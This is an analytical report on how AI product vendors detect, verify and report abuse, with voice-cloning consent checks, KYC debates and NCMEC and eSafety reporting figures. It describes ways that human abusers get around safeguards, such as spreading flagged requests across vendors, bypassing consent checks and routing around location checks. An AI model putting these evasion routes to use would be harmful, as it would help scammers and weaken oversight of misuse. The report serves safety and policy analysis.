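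A separate option, Safety Retention, lets OpenAI keep flagged content from a particular customer and have people read it if OpenAI considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. A vendor with zero retention today therefore can't promise its users that the arrangement will cover every future model.

The systems that search across requests focus on the most serious misuse. Anthropic designed its equivalent, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, to look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for stolen login credentials, so someone who uses a chatbot to write romance scams might never trigger it.

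### What a vendor can add

A vendor can see sign-ups, payments and finished products that never reach the developer. It can also check prompts itself, for example with OpenAI's Moderation API, a free classifier for harmful content. Vendors can request the classifier's scores along with a model's answer. OpenAI keeps no abuse-monitoring logs of calls to the Moderation API, so a vendor that wants to identify repeat offenders has to save the scores itself.

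Vendors that run open-weight models can moderate content on their own machines. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight classifiers that judge content against a policy the vendor writes, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Introduces GPT-OSS-Safeguard Models for Online Harm Classification*. The vendor of a voice tool, for instance, could write a rule about imitating politicians, which a general filter might not include.

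Product design can reduce the amount of abuse a vendor has to find. OpenAI suggests limiting the length of prompts and answers, replacing free text with menus, and returning approved material where possible. These limits suit a chatbot that answers questions about parcel deliveries, but a website builder or companion app would lose most of its appeal if users could only choose from a menu. OpenAI also recommends that vendors give users an easy way to report problems and have a person monitor the reports.

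Research on detecting abuse from patterns of use predates ChatGPT. In *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020) considered how cloud companies could tell what their customers were doing with rented AI services such as face recognition. They observed that Amazon, Microsoft and Google charged by use and so already recorded requests, and that these records could also reveal suspicious behaviour.

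The paper suggests several warning signs of face recognition misuse. A very high rate of requests, or a large number of different faces, could mean that a customer is watching a population. Repeated searches for one face could mean that the customer is tracking an individual. A customer whose images often contain both crowds and placards may be monitoring protests. The paper also proposes looking for sudden changes in a customer's behaviour and for customers who behave unlike the rest, which could reveal kinds of misuse nobody had predicted. It stresses that such patterns often only suggest misuse and need further investigation.

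*Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*, a follow-up by Javadi, Norval and colleagues, tested part of the idea. The researchers used clustering, which groups similar data, to estimate how many different people's faces a service had processed. They also grouped customers by their patterns of use and picked out the unusual ones. The methods showed promise, but these demonstrations don't establish how many abusers such a system would catch at a real company.

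The same approach can work for generative tools, and a vendor can apply it to individual users. A voice tool could look for one account that clones dozens of voices in a day, the counterpart of many different faces. A website builder could look for accounts that make login pages for several unrelated banks. Payment records add evidence missing from prompts, such as ten trial accounts that share a card. Legitimate customers, such as a translation agency or a busy web designer, could also set off some of these alarms.

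Privacy law makes counting requests more attractive than reading prompts. Javadi and colleagues point out that under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, a company that analyses personal data to monitor its customers probably takes on its own legal duties for that data. Analysing sensitive information, such as health details, would probably require the explicit consent of the person concerned, but the company can't tell whom to ask until it has processed the information. Aggregate figures on request rates are less likely to count as personal data.

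A vendor that hosts what its users make can also scan the finished product, as Lovable began to do every day in July 2025. This works even if a criminal has spread the job over many harmless-looking prompts or two accounts, because the finished page must still resemble the bank's. The scan fails if the criminal downloads the code and publishes it elsewhere. Vendors of voice tools have a similar problem, since a user can save a cloned voice and play it over the telephone, where the vendor cannot hear it.

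### Why most flags are false

Most alarms about phishing pages are false, and the same arithmetic applies to flagged users. Suppose a vendor has 100,000 users, 100 of them abusers, and its detector catches 90% of the abusers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 abusers and 999 other users, so only about 8% of the flagged users would be abusers.

At ten minutes per case, the 1,089 flags will take one full-time employee about four and a half weeks to review. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%, with the detector still catching as many abusers.

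An easier improvement is to combine signals. Suppose the vendor also checks whether flagged users share a payment card with another account, and that 80% of the abusers and 5% of the honest users do. If the vendor keeps only the flags that meet both criteria, 72 abusers and about 50 honest people remain, so roughly 59% of the flags are correct. However, the vendor now misses 28 abusers instead of ten. The gain depends on the two signals' errors being unrelated. For example, students in a cybersecurity course would trigger both signals if they all asked about malware from accounts on the college's card.

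False alarms also make it harder for the developer to judge a vendor. If the vendor in this example bans all 90 abusers it has caught, 999 of the original 1,089 flags will remain, a drop of 8%. A developer looking at total flags might conclude that the vendor had ignored the warning. A vendor ten times larger would also produce ten times as many flags, even with equally honest users. The developer could compare flags per user instead, but a handful of dangerous people could then go unnoticed in a large customer base. Safety identifiers help because they show whether the flags come from a few persistent users or are scattered among thousands.

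False flags also accumulate over time. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of innocent requests and its errors are independent, an honest user who sends 100 requests has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. OpenAI and Microsoft therefore have good reason to look for repeated violations before suspending anyone.

### One abuser, twenty vendors

If vendors wait for several flags before acting against a user, an abuser can avoid detection by spreading requests across many vendors. Suppose someone sends 100 requests a week that a classifier would flag, and each vendor acts only when one user reaches ten flags in a week. A vendor that received all the requests would catch the abuser quickly. If the abuser spreads them evenly over 20 vendors, each receives five and does nothing, although the total is ten times the limit.

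Lowering the limit to five would catch the abuser, but also many innocent people. An honest user who sends 200 requests a week, each with the same 1% chance of a false flag, has about a one in 25,000 chance of reaching ten flags but about a one in 20 chance of reaching five. Among 100,000 such users, false alarms would rise from about four a week to about 5,200.

It would be better to add up the abuser's flags across vendors, but no single developer can do this if the vendors rent models from several companies. Even a developer that supplies all 20 vendors receives the requests under 20 keys, and can combine them only if it can recognise the same person behind each. The safety identifiers may or may not help with this.

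| How the two vendors identify the person | Can the developer match the codes? |
|---|---|
| Both hash the same email address in the same way | Yes |
| Each adds its own secret text to the address before hashing | No |
| Both hash their own internal account numbers | No, and two strangers with the same number could appear to be one person |
| The person gives each vendor a different email address | No |
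| Both send a code for the browsing session | No |
| One rents from OpenAI directly and the other through Azure | No, because OpenAI does not receive the Azure traffic |
| One sends no identifier | No |

OpenAI tells vendors to hash a username or email address but does not prescribe a common method, so a user's identifiers at two vendors match only if both happen to hash the same detail in the same way. OpenAI also says its warnings and deactivations apply to an identifier within one customer's organisation. A user blocked at one vendor may therefore still be able to use OpenAI's models through another.

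If all vendors hashed users' email addresses in the same way, the developer could match users across vendors more easily, but users would have less privacy. Anyone with the hashes and a list of email addresses could hash the list and look for matches, which would reveal many users' identities. Adding secret text before hashing prevents this, but if each vendor uses its own secret, the developer can't match users across vendors.

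A developer that retains prompts can also link accounts by searching them for similarities. Twenty accounts might use the same unusual wording, name the same target, or send stolen passwords to the same address. Anthropic says it stores data partly to connect activity across time and accounts.

Customer-controlled storage makes it harder to detect one person spreading misuse across accounts at different vendors. OpenAI says people may coordinate across accounts to hide misuse, and its automated system could compare accounts within one vendor's storage. But if 20 vendors each hold their own prompts, and OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of each alert, the staff may have little evidence that the alerts concern one person. In this example there might be no alerts at all, because the abuser never reaches the limit at any vendor.

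## Do vendors check who their customers are?

A vendor's chances of keeping a banned user out depend on what it asked for at sign-up, and some vendors ask only for an email address.

### Five different checks

People use "verification" to mean checking for at least five things: a working email address, a payment card, an identity document, proof of age, and proof that someone agrees to the use of their face or voice. A vendor can run any of these checks without the others.

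Confirming an email address shows that somebody can read mail sent there. It stops the simplest automated sign-ups and gives the vendor somewhere to send a warning, but a banned user can create a new address in minutes. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which accuses the voice company Speechify of unfair practices, lists email confirmation alongside identity documents as a form of identity verification. Email confirmation is a weak form of it, since an address need not reveal anything about its owner.

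A payment card is harder to replace, and the police can ask the bank who owns it, although a criminal may use a stolen card. The price itself deters very few scammers. ElevenLabs, a large voice company, offers voice cloning from $6 a month, according to the software firm Fora Soft. FBI figures cited in the complaint show that scam victims aged 60 and over reported losing an average of more than $38,000 in 2025.

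An identity document ties the account to a legal name, so the vendor can refuse the same document after a ban and the police have somebody to look for. But it does not show what the customer intends to do. In the earlier example of the fake login page, both the criminal and the bank's real contractor could produce a passport.

Age checks mainly protect the customer. The vendor of a companion app that offers sexual conversation needs to know whether a user is an adult, but doesn't need the user's name. Children can lie when asked to type a date of birth, and software that estimates age from a face is least reliable for people close to the age limit. An identity document is more reliable, but it also gives the vendor the user's name and often their address. Age checks do little to prevent fraud, because most fraudsters can prove that they are adults.

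A vendor can know who a customer is without knowing whether the person whose voice is being cloned has consented. That person may never have heard of the vendor. A customer who has shown a passport can still clone a former partner's voice without permission, and an anonymous customer can clone their own voice without wronging anyone.

### Six voice-cloning products

In March 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports tested how six voice cloning companies handled consent. Its study, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse*, covers products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. The researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing recordings with each product. They also sent the companies questions and read their privacy policies, according to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*.

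ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo required researchers only to tick a box, or make a similar statement, confirming that they had the legal right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) adds that these products had no technical means of confirming the speaker's consent or limiting customers to their own voices.

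Descript and Resemble AI did more, each adding a technical step meant to show that the speaker was taking part. The researchers got past Resemble AI's step, though the resulting clone was unconvincing, and noted that a user could easily bypass Descript's too. NBC Miami judged Descript's the only "somewhat effective" safeguard of the six.

Four of the companies asked for only a name or email address to open an account, but these were not the same four that relied on a ticked box. The table combines both results with the prices NBC Miami reported.

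| Product, March 2025 | What the customer had to supply | Check on the speaker's consent |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | $5 for a clone | The user's own statement |
| Resemble AI | $1 for a clone | A technical check, which researchers got past |
| Descript | Name or email address | A technical check, which researchers judged easy to bypass |
| Speechify | Name or email address | The user's own statement |
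| Lovo | Name or email address | The user's own statement |
| PlayHT | Name or email address | The user's own statement |

Half of the products therefore had neither a payment record nor a check that the speaker had consented. ElevenLabs could trace the payer but did not verify consent, while Descript checked for consent but had no payment record.

Consumer Reports chose companies with differing approaches instead of surveying the market, and not all of them answered its questions. It tested whether a stranger could make a clone, but not whether the company would have noticed a scam afterwards. A vendor with a weak sign-up process might still catch and ban people later.

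Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reports that ElevenLabs made roughly this case in its reply, citing customer screening, a "voice CAPTCHA" that tests whether users are cloning their own voice, and a tool that blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures. The blocking tool does not protect the usual victim of a family-emergency scam, because the relative being impersonated is not a public figure. The voice CAPTCHA applies to the company's high-fidelity cloning tool, which probably explains why the researchers only had to tick a box. Resemble AI told NBC News that it had "implemented robust safeguards". Speechify did not answer Consumer Reports' questions, according to the Consumer Federation of America.

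Several of these companies, including ElevenLabs, train their own voice models, so no outside developer could require a stricter check. Other companies, such as HighLevel, rent voice models. HighLevel's *Create and Use Voice AI Voice Cloning* describes how customers of its business software can clone a voice for a telephone agent. The customer picks ElevenLabs or Cartesia as the provider, then uploads a recording or makes one in the browser. A check at ElevenLabs protects the speaker only if HighLevel's software applies it to whoever supplies that recording. If one provider's check is stricter, a customer who wants to avoid it can try the other.

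### What ElevenLabs and Speechify require now

In early 2023, people used ElevenLabs' software to make celebrities appear to say vile things. The company blamed "free anonymous accounts" and moved voice cloning to its paid plans, according to PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes after 'voice cloning' tool used to make celebrities*. Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* reports that it had also considered requiring full identification or checking every cloning request by hand. Payment was the easiest of these options for customers, and it did not address whether the person whose voice was cloned had consented. Two years later, Consumer Reports' researchers could still clone a colleague's voice with only their own statement as evidence of consent.

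ElevenLabs now says that it vets customers at sign-up, but doesn't explain how. It also says, in its help article *Are there any restrictions on what voices I can upload*, that it can instantly trace all generated audio to the user responsible. However, tracing leads only to an account, and identifying the person behind it requires a genuine payment card or some other reliable record.

ElevenLabs is stricter about Professional Voice Cloning, which trains a model on a large set of recordings and costs at least $22 a month at the standard price. Customers can clone only their own voice. After uploading the recordings, the customer has ten seconds to read a displayed text aloud, and the company compares that voice with the one in the recordings. Someone who fails five times has to ask the help centre for a manual check.

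ElevenLabs' requirements for Instant Voice Cloning, the cheaper product that works from a short sample, are less clear. FreeAcademy's *Voice Cloning*, an online lesson, claims that as of 2026 ElevenLabs verifies every clone, but ElevenLabs itself describes the check as part of its professional product.

Speechify has changed more, at least on paper. The Consumer Federation of America and law students at UCLA tested its reading app and its voiceover product, Speechify Studio, for their July 2026 complaint to regulators. Both products asked only for an email address at sign-up. Studio also asked for a script to be read aloud and a box to be ticked, but the testers found that neither step established that the speaker had agreed to have their voice cloned. They cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure.

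The complaint itself states that cloning in Studio requires a paid plan, so the customer has given at least some payment details. Its claim that abusers leave no digital trail to a real person is therefore overstated. However, the testers found that a voice cloned in Studio also worked in the free app, which weakens payment as a control on later use.

Speechify also sells voice cloning through an API to companies that build it into their own products. These companies used to declare a speaker's consent by sending the speaker's name and email address, but Speechify ended that method on 23 September 2026, according to its *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*. Their software must now request a phrase from Speechify, show it to the speaker and record them reading it. Speechify transcribes the recording, compares the transcript with the phrase and keeps the recording as proof of consent.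 In an earlier update, *consent recordings are matched against the voice being cloned*, Speechify said it had also begun to reject recordings whose voice doesn't match the one being cloned, even if the phrase is read correctly.

A rule like this applies to the end user even when there are several firms in between, because nobody can get a clone without a valid recording. By contrast, most of the developer requirements described earlier only require a vendor to promise something. Speechify gave vendors much less notice than its standard 12 months, explaining that cloning without checking consent was "a safety liability".

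The new rule has gaps. Voices that customers cloned under the old method still work. Speechify no longer asks for the speaker's email address, so it has better evidence of consent but slightly less information about who the speaker is. The documentation covers the API but not Studio, the product that the Consumer Federation of America judged inadequate.

Speechify also refuses voice cloning requests from places where it does not offer the service, but it judges location by the IP address that sends the request. When a vendor's server sends the request, Speechify checks the server's location, not the end user's. A person in a blocked country could therefore pass the check by using a vendor whose server is in an allowed country.

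The table separates what companies state from what outsiders have tested. It includes Lovable (the website builder in the fake UPS case) and, for comparison, Anthropic. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company is introducing identity and business checks for a few uses, through a contractor called Persona.

| Product | Check on the customer | Check on consent | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
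| ElevenLabs, instant cloning | Paid plan, plus vetting it does not describe | User's own statement in 2025; current rule unclear | Customer check stated; consent tested in 2025 |
| ElevenLabs, professional cloning | As above | Timed reading, matched to the uploaded voice | Stated |
| Speechify API | Paid plan | Issued phrase, matched to the cloned voice | Stated |
| Speechify Studio | Email address, then a paid plan to clone | Script and ticked box, which did not establish consent | Tested, 2026 |
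| Lovable | Free account | Does not apply | Observed by Proofpoint, 2025 |
| Anthropic's Claude | Identity or business check for a few uses | Does not apply | Stated |

The newest and strictest consent rules are all in the "stated" rows. That is no reason to think they are false, but in 2025 two companies' technical checks sounded sensible and were easy to bypass. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* recommends recording a fresh phrase directly from a microphone, but concedes that this design is "not foolproof".

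### The case for know-your-customer checks

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking. Banks find out who a customer is and what the account is for, assess the customer's risk, watch for unexpected activity and report suspicions to the authorities. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes how AI companies could do the same for users of dangerous capabilities. They could ask for an identity document or a photograph, establish the intended use, request evidence that the customer works responsibly, and monitor prompts and outputs for anything suspicious.

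Vendors can monitor more accurately when they know a customer's purpose. In BlueDot Impact's example, a genuine security firm asks for help finding weaknesses in a bank's systems so that it can fix them, and an unknown group in North Korea makes the same request. A vendor can tell the two apart if it has checked the firm's registration and its contract with the bank.

Identity checks would also make safety identifiers harder to evade. If a vendor derived the identifier from a verified identity instead of an email address, a banned user would keep the same identifier after opening a new account, and the developer still wouldn't learn the user's name.

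According to Gradient Flow, Consumer Reports wants voice-cloning companies to collect card details and adopt know-your-customer (KYC) practices. Consumer Reports also suggests that they consider supervised cloning instead of do-it-yourself products. The Consumer Federation of America argues that victims cannot protect themselves because they have no dealings with the company that cloned the voice. It adds that anonymous accounts leave victims with nobody to pursue.

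The idea of know-your-customer (KYC) checks has spread beyond banks. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that companies renting out computing power should identify customers who use enough of it to train the most capable models. According to Kelley Drye's *AG Chronicles* (2026), fifty state attorneys general in July 2026 supported reducing illegal robocalls through stronger KYC rules for telephone companies that put calls onto the network. A scammer with a cloned voice usually needs a telephone line, so customer checks by telephone companies could stop some calls that the voice-cloning company missed.

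Egan and Heim's scheme would intrude less on customers' privacy than KYC at a chatbot vendor. Cloud companies already count the computing time they bill for, and the proposal uses that count to decide which customers to examine, so nobody has to read what the customer is doing. A companion app vendor that checked identities, however, would attach a legal name to a record of intimate conversations.

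### The case against

The main privacy objection concerns that record. BlueDot Impact notes that people use AI as a therapist or a close friend, and that linking what they reveal to a verified identity could cause many kinds of harm. A leak would also be worse, because chats stored under verified names could be used for blackmail, while chats stored under nicknames can embarrass few people. A vendor can keep identity documents off its own machines by hiring a specialist to check them, but the specialist then holds documents from the customers of many vendors.

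Consent checks also create sensitive records. Speechify keeps a recording of the speaker's voice with their full name, which is what someone trying to impersonate them would want.

Document checks exclude people without a current passport or driving licence, and people with good reason to hide their name, such as someone asking about an abusive partner. Strict consent checks can exclude some of the people voice cloning helps most. Axios mentions its value to people who cannot speak, but someone who has already lost their voice to illness may have hours of old recordings and no way to read a new phrase aloud. Speechify's rule that nobody may consent on the speaker's behalf blocks impostors, but it would also stop a husband or wife from consenting for a spouse who can't speak. Manual verification, which ElevenLabs offers after repeated failures, may be the only fair solution, but it requires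 staff.

The cost of identity checks is disputed. The Consumer Federation of America says that Speechify could add them without substantial expense, but it bases this on a pricing guide from ComplyCube, which sells such checks. The fee per check also matters more to some businesses than to others. Suppose a small vendor has 100,000 free users, 3% of whom go on to pay $20 a month, and each check costs $1. Checking everyone at sign-up would cost $100,000, while first-month revenue would be $60,000. Checking only paying users would cost $3,000 but miss every abuser who stays on the free plan.

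Determined criminals will pass some checks with stolen documents or through an accomplice with a clean record. They can also avoid vendors by using open-source tools. Gradient Flow notes that these tools can already produce convincing clones from a short sample, and nobody checks the identity of a person who runs one at home.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because plenty of abuse is casual. A teenager who wants to humiliate a teacher with a cloned voice may give up when the software asks the teacher to read a phrase, even if a professional gang would not. It is unknown how much abuse is casual. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, received more than 845,000 reports of impostor scams in 2024 but has no figures for how many used voice cloning, Axios reports. Neither supporters nor opponents of KYC can therefore show how many scams it would prevent.

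### Which uses warrant a check

People disagree less about identity checks when they consider particular uses. Even those most worried about privacy can accept checks for advanced hacking tools or help with dangerous biology, where one customer could do great harm and most legitimate customers work for organisations that can vouch for them. Supporters of know-your-customer (KYC) checks have little reason to require a passport from someone who wants help with a cover letter.

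Voice and face cloning fall in between. Both sides can support checking that the person being cloned has consented, because this directly addresses cloning without permission and doesn't have to identify the customer. They disagree about whether the customer should also show an identity document. The argument for requiring one is strongest when the customer wants to clone someone else, because a false claim of consent would then harm that person.

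A website builder could ask for proof of a bank's permission only when a customer tries to publish a page in that bank's name. A coding tool could ask for authorisation when a customer wants to test someone else's servers. A companion app mainly needs proof of age, and a full identity check there would collect the most sensitive records while doing the least to prevent fraud.

Checking identity only when a customer makes a risky request also spares most customers from having to show documents. Suppose a vendor has 100,000 users, 100 of them abusers, and an identity check stops 70% of abusers and drives away 5% of honest users. Checking everyone would stop 70 abusers and lose 4,995 honest users, about 71 for each abuser stopped. If only 2,000 users, including 80 of the abusers, ever ask to clone another person's voice, checking just those users would stop 56 abusers and lose 96 honest users,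 fewer than two for each abuser stopped.

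## What do vendors disclose about the abuse they find?

A vendor that checks its customers and scans their requests could publish how many accounts it banned last quarter and why, how many pages it took down, and how many cases it sent to the authorities. In 2024 the Center for American Progress asked model developers to publish such figures in a standard form and to include figures from the vendors they supply.

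Public figures about individual vendors come mainly from three sources. Some companies contribute to voluntary progress reports. A US clearing house counts the reports of child sexual abuse that companies send it. In October 2025, an Australian regulator ordered the companies behind four companion apps to answer questions about their safety work. All three sources concentrate on harm to children, so they contain very little about phishing pages, cloned voices or romance scams.

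### Voluntary progress reports

In April 2024 ten companies joined Safety by Design, a set of commitments to prevent people from using generative AI to sexually abuse children. Thorn, a non-profit that works against such abuse, ran the project with another organisation, All Tech Is Human. An eleventh, Invoke, joined that July. Most of the eleven are model developers, such as OpenAI and Google, but Invoke and Civitai are vendors. Civitai hosts models that other people made, and Invoke sells image-generation software without training a model of its own. Metaphysic, which makes video effects for film studios with its own models, is a borderline case.

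Every company promised to publish its progress, and Thorn recommended doing so every three months. Only Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic adopted that schedule, according to Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*. The large developers chose to report once a year. Civitai and Invoke had each announced quarterly updates as part of their pledges, so these two vendors promised more frequent reports than the large developers.

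*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) covers all eleven companies for the year to April 2025. Thorn gathered the information through a survey and some follow-up interviews, and did not audit it. Companies that published their own transparency reports could send a link instead, and five did, so readers can't easily compare figures across companies.

Thorn also compared what some companies said they had done with what they had promised. It saw no gap at Civitai or Invoke on keeping abuse material out of training data, but this means little because neither company trains models.

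Metaphysic reported that it had checked all its datasets, found no child sexual abuse material and therefore sent no reports to the authorities. This is fairly believable, even without an audit. Metaphysic gets its footage from film studios, which must guarantee that it contains nothing illegal, and says its staff look at every piece. However, the checks cover only what goes into Metaphysic's models, not what anyone does with the models afterwards.

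A company can also follow the principles without joining the reporting scheme. McDowell (2026) writes in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that the approach of the video-generation company Runway "closely aligns" with Thorn's. Runway was not among the eleven companies in the 2025 report.

### Reports to the US clearing house

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected child sexual exploitation and passes them to the police. US companies must report such material once they become aware of it, but *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of 15 technology firms' disclosures, points out that they don't have to look for it. A vendor that never scans anything can therefore report nothing without breaking this rule.

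More than 2,000 companies have registered to send reports to NCMEC, but just over 300 sent any in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The rest may have had nothing to report, or may not have looked. NCMEC also shares a list of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which companies can use to scan their systems. At the end of 2025, 78 companies were receiving the list.

NCMEC publishes yearly counts of the reports each company submits. Its *2023 CyberTipline Reports by Electronic Service Providers (ESP)* (2024) lists one report from Anthropic and 1,493 from Adobe. These counts are not a reliable comparison of how the two companies' customers behaved, because Anthropic was selling a text chatbot, while Adobe stores its customers' pictures.

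By 2025 generative AI companies were filing many more reports. Invoke filed 2,838 and X.AI filed over 135,000, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). OpenAI filed about 75,000 in the first half of the year. Invoke's total shows that a vendor without its own model can detect and report this kind of abuse in quantity.

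None of Invoke's 2,838 reports contained usable information about where the suspect or child was. Without that, NCMEC can't choose a police force to send a report to, although US federal agencies can still see it. NCMEC named twelve companies that each sent at least 100 reports in 2025 and gave too little information in more than half of them to show where the offence took place. The list included Invoke and Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI.

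A report can lack a location because the company never collected one or because it left the information out. X.AI had left it out, and more than 90% of its reports were unusable at first. After NCMEC complained to its sister company X Corp., X.AI resubmitted all of them with fuller details about the users. Amazon's AI division told NCMEC that it had designed its systems not to collect or keep information about the user or the content. It is unclear which explanation applies to Invoke. A vendor that asks for little information at sign-up will have little to pass on, though it can still record the network address behind each request.

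Pressure from politicians seems to have helped. In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, questioned eight companies about their reports, including X.AI and Amazon. NCMEC later told him that all eight had significantly improved, according to the committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Neither Invoke nor Character Technologies was among the eight.

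NCMEC's table also counts reports by the company that sent them, which may not be the company whose tool someone misused. If a teenager makes a fake nude of a classmate with a small image app and posts it on Instagram, Meta may report it while the app's maker reports nothing. A company's total can also combine several products. Snapchat sent over 752,000 reports in 2025, but that total doesn't separate its My AI chatbot from messages between people. In June 2026 Senator Ossoff's office (2026) asked NCMEC which companies' generative AI platforms appear in the content of reports, which would be more useful for judging a vendor.

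### How 380,000 reports misled the public

In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, up from 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had sent 380,000 of the 485,000. Newspapers and senators took this as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images.

Six months later, Bloomberg found that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon had been scanning its planned training data for matches with known abuse images. Each time the software found a match, Amazon filed a report and ticked a box marked "Generative AI". Amazon had also set the software to accept loose matches to avoid missing anything. It admitted that this produced a high percentage of false positives, so many of the reported files may not have shown abuse.

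Pfefferkorn blames NCMEC's form as well as Amazon. The form had a single box for generative AI, which companies ticked whether they were reporting an AI-generated image, a typed request for one, an old image that a user had uploaded, or a file in a training set. Companies could explain why they had ticked it in a text field, but Amazon didn't. NCMEC replied that it was redesigning its systems to allow more detail, but that the quality of its reports would always depend on the information companies chose to give.

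NCMEC first counted 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025, including 1.1 million from Amazon. Its *Generative AI (GAI)* page now gives a total of more than 400,000, roughly what remains without Amazon's. In more than 200,000 of those, NCMEC can't tell how AI was used. An earlier version of the page put that number at 133,000.

Of the reports NCMEC could classify, over 145,000 involved users who gave an AI tool an existing abuse file without typing a prompt. Only about 7,000 involved users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse images. The difference may partly reflect what is easy to detect, since software can match an uploaded file against a list of known images, but a newly generated image isn't on any list.

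### What four companion apps had to reveal

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can issue notices ordering companies to explain how they protect users. On 16 October 2025 it sent notices to Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, covering July to September of that year. It published the answers in 2026 as *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*.

All four depend on outside models. About two-thirds of the models in Character.AI's service came from other companies or from volunteers who share adapted models online. Chub AI used only volunteers' models and had further adapted more than half of them. Outside models made up 56% of Chai's total and 83% of Nomi's.

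The table shows how many user reports each company received worldwide and confirmed as breaches of its own rules, along with the resources it had for finding abuse. The last row comes from eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australian children.

| July–September 2025 | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed reports: child sexual exploitation | 1,527 | 8 | 47 | 2 |
| Confirmed reports: pornography | 3,164 | 504 | Terms did not mention it | 0 |
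| Confirmed reports: self-harm | 642 | 28 | Terms did not mention it | 2 |
| Safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Models with no check on prompts for new child abuse material | 0% | 22% | 44% | 33% |
| Models with no check on outputs for it | 0% | 11% | 89% | 50% |
| Australian children aged 10–17 who had ever used the app | 5% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Character.AI looks worst in the first three rows and best in the next three. Size explains part of this. About five times as many Australian children had used Character.AI as Chai, and Character.AI confirmed about six times as many reports of pornography. But it confirmed 190 times as many reports of child sexual exploitation, which size can't plausibly explain. (The survey is only a rough guide, since it covers children in one country and the reports came from users of all ages everywhere.)

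Character.AI may have had more of this abuse, its users may have found it easier to report, or its staff may have confirmed reports that Chai's staff would have dismissed. Chai has since upgraded its reporting system, so its count could rise even if people use the app the same way.

A company's rules also affect how many breaches it counts. Chub AI's terms didn't mention pornography or self-harm, so no report about either could count as a breach. All 47 of its reports concerned drawings and came from "trusted flaggers", who are outsiders with recognised expertise.

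User reports are a particularly poor measure of abuse on companion apps, because each conversation usually involves only one human. A user who is upset by something the chatbot writes may report it, but a user who asks for abuse material and gets it has no reason to. On a social network, somebody else might see the material and complain. Nomi doesn't let users share their characters, so other users are unlikely to see what someone has made. Its two reports of child sexual exploitation in three months are therefore weak evidence of how much occurred, especially as nobody on its staff of seven worked specifically on safety.

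The answers about enforcement are more informative than the counts:

- Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly asked for child abuse material, a response eSafety considered inappropriate for something illegal.
- Character.AI did not ban or suspend users for requesting new abuse material, but did so if the model produced it. It reported known abuse images that users uploaded to NCMEC, but not requests for new material.
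- Chai and Nomi did not say that they reported any such material to NCMEC or the police.
- Chub AI said it removed abuse images it found in users' prompts, reported them to the authorities and deleted the account.

Chub AI gave the strictest answer, yet it had no dedicated safety staff and did not check any of its models' outputs for such material. eSafety expects truthful answers but did not test any of the companies' claims. A company that must answer a regulator has more reason to be careful than one filling in a voluntary survey, but the evidence is self-reported in both cases.

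The notices gave outsiders details that companies rarely volunteer, such as how many of their models they don't check. The notices may also have led to some improvements. Nomi said it had got better at detecting child abuse and self-harm material, and Chai began to redirect some harmful prompts as they arrived. Other changes only affected who could use the apps. Character.AI introduced age checks in Australia and ended chat for under-18s there, while Chai stopped offering free access.

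Chub AI withdrew from Australia on 1 October 2025, according to eSafety's findings. eSafety also lists the withdrawal among the developments that followed its notices, although it sent the notices two weeks after Chub AI withdrew. Earlier contact with eSafety could still have prompted the decision. Before it withdrew, Chub AI showed Australians who searched for some restricted characters a message advising them to use a VPN, which hides a user's location.

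### Why a count needs more than a number

NCMEC warns that its figures represent "only a level of reporting". Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in 2025, after a 2024 law began requiring companies to send them. NCMEC attributes the rise mainly to the law exposing crimes that were already happening. A similar jump in a vendor's bans could reflect more abuse, a better filter or rewritten rules.

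Dividing the number of bans by the number of users helps less than one might expect. The table compares three imaginary companion apps and assumes that every ban is correct.

| | App A | App B | App C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 5,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Bans reported | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Bans per 100,000 users | 500 | 10 | 0 |
| Actual abusers | 600 | 20,000 | 600 |
| Share of abusers caught | 83% | 2.5% | 0% |

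A has by far the best monitoring, and C has exactly the same abuse problem as A but isn't looking for it. The ban counts don't show this. A and B report the same number of bans, and adjusting for size makes A look fifty times worse than B and makes C look perfect. The last two rows would show the difference, but no vendor can fill them in by counting its own bans.

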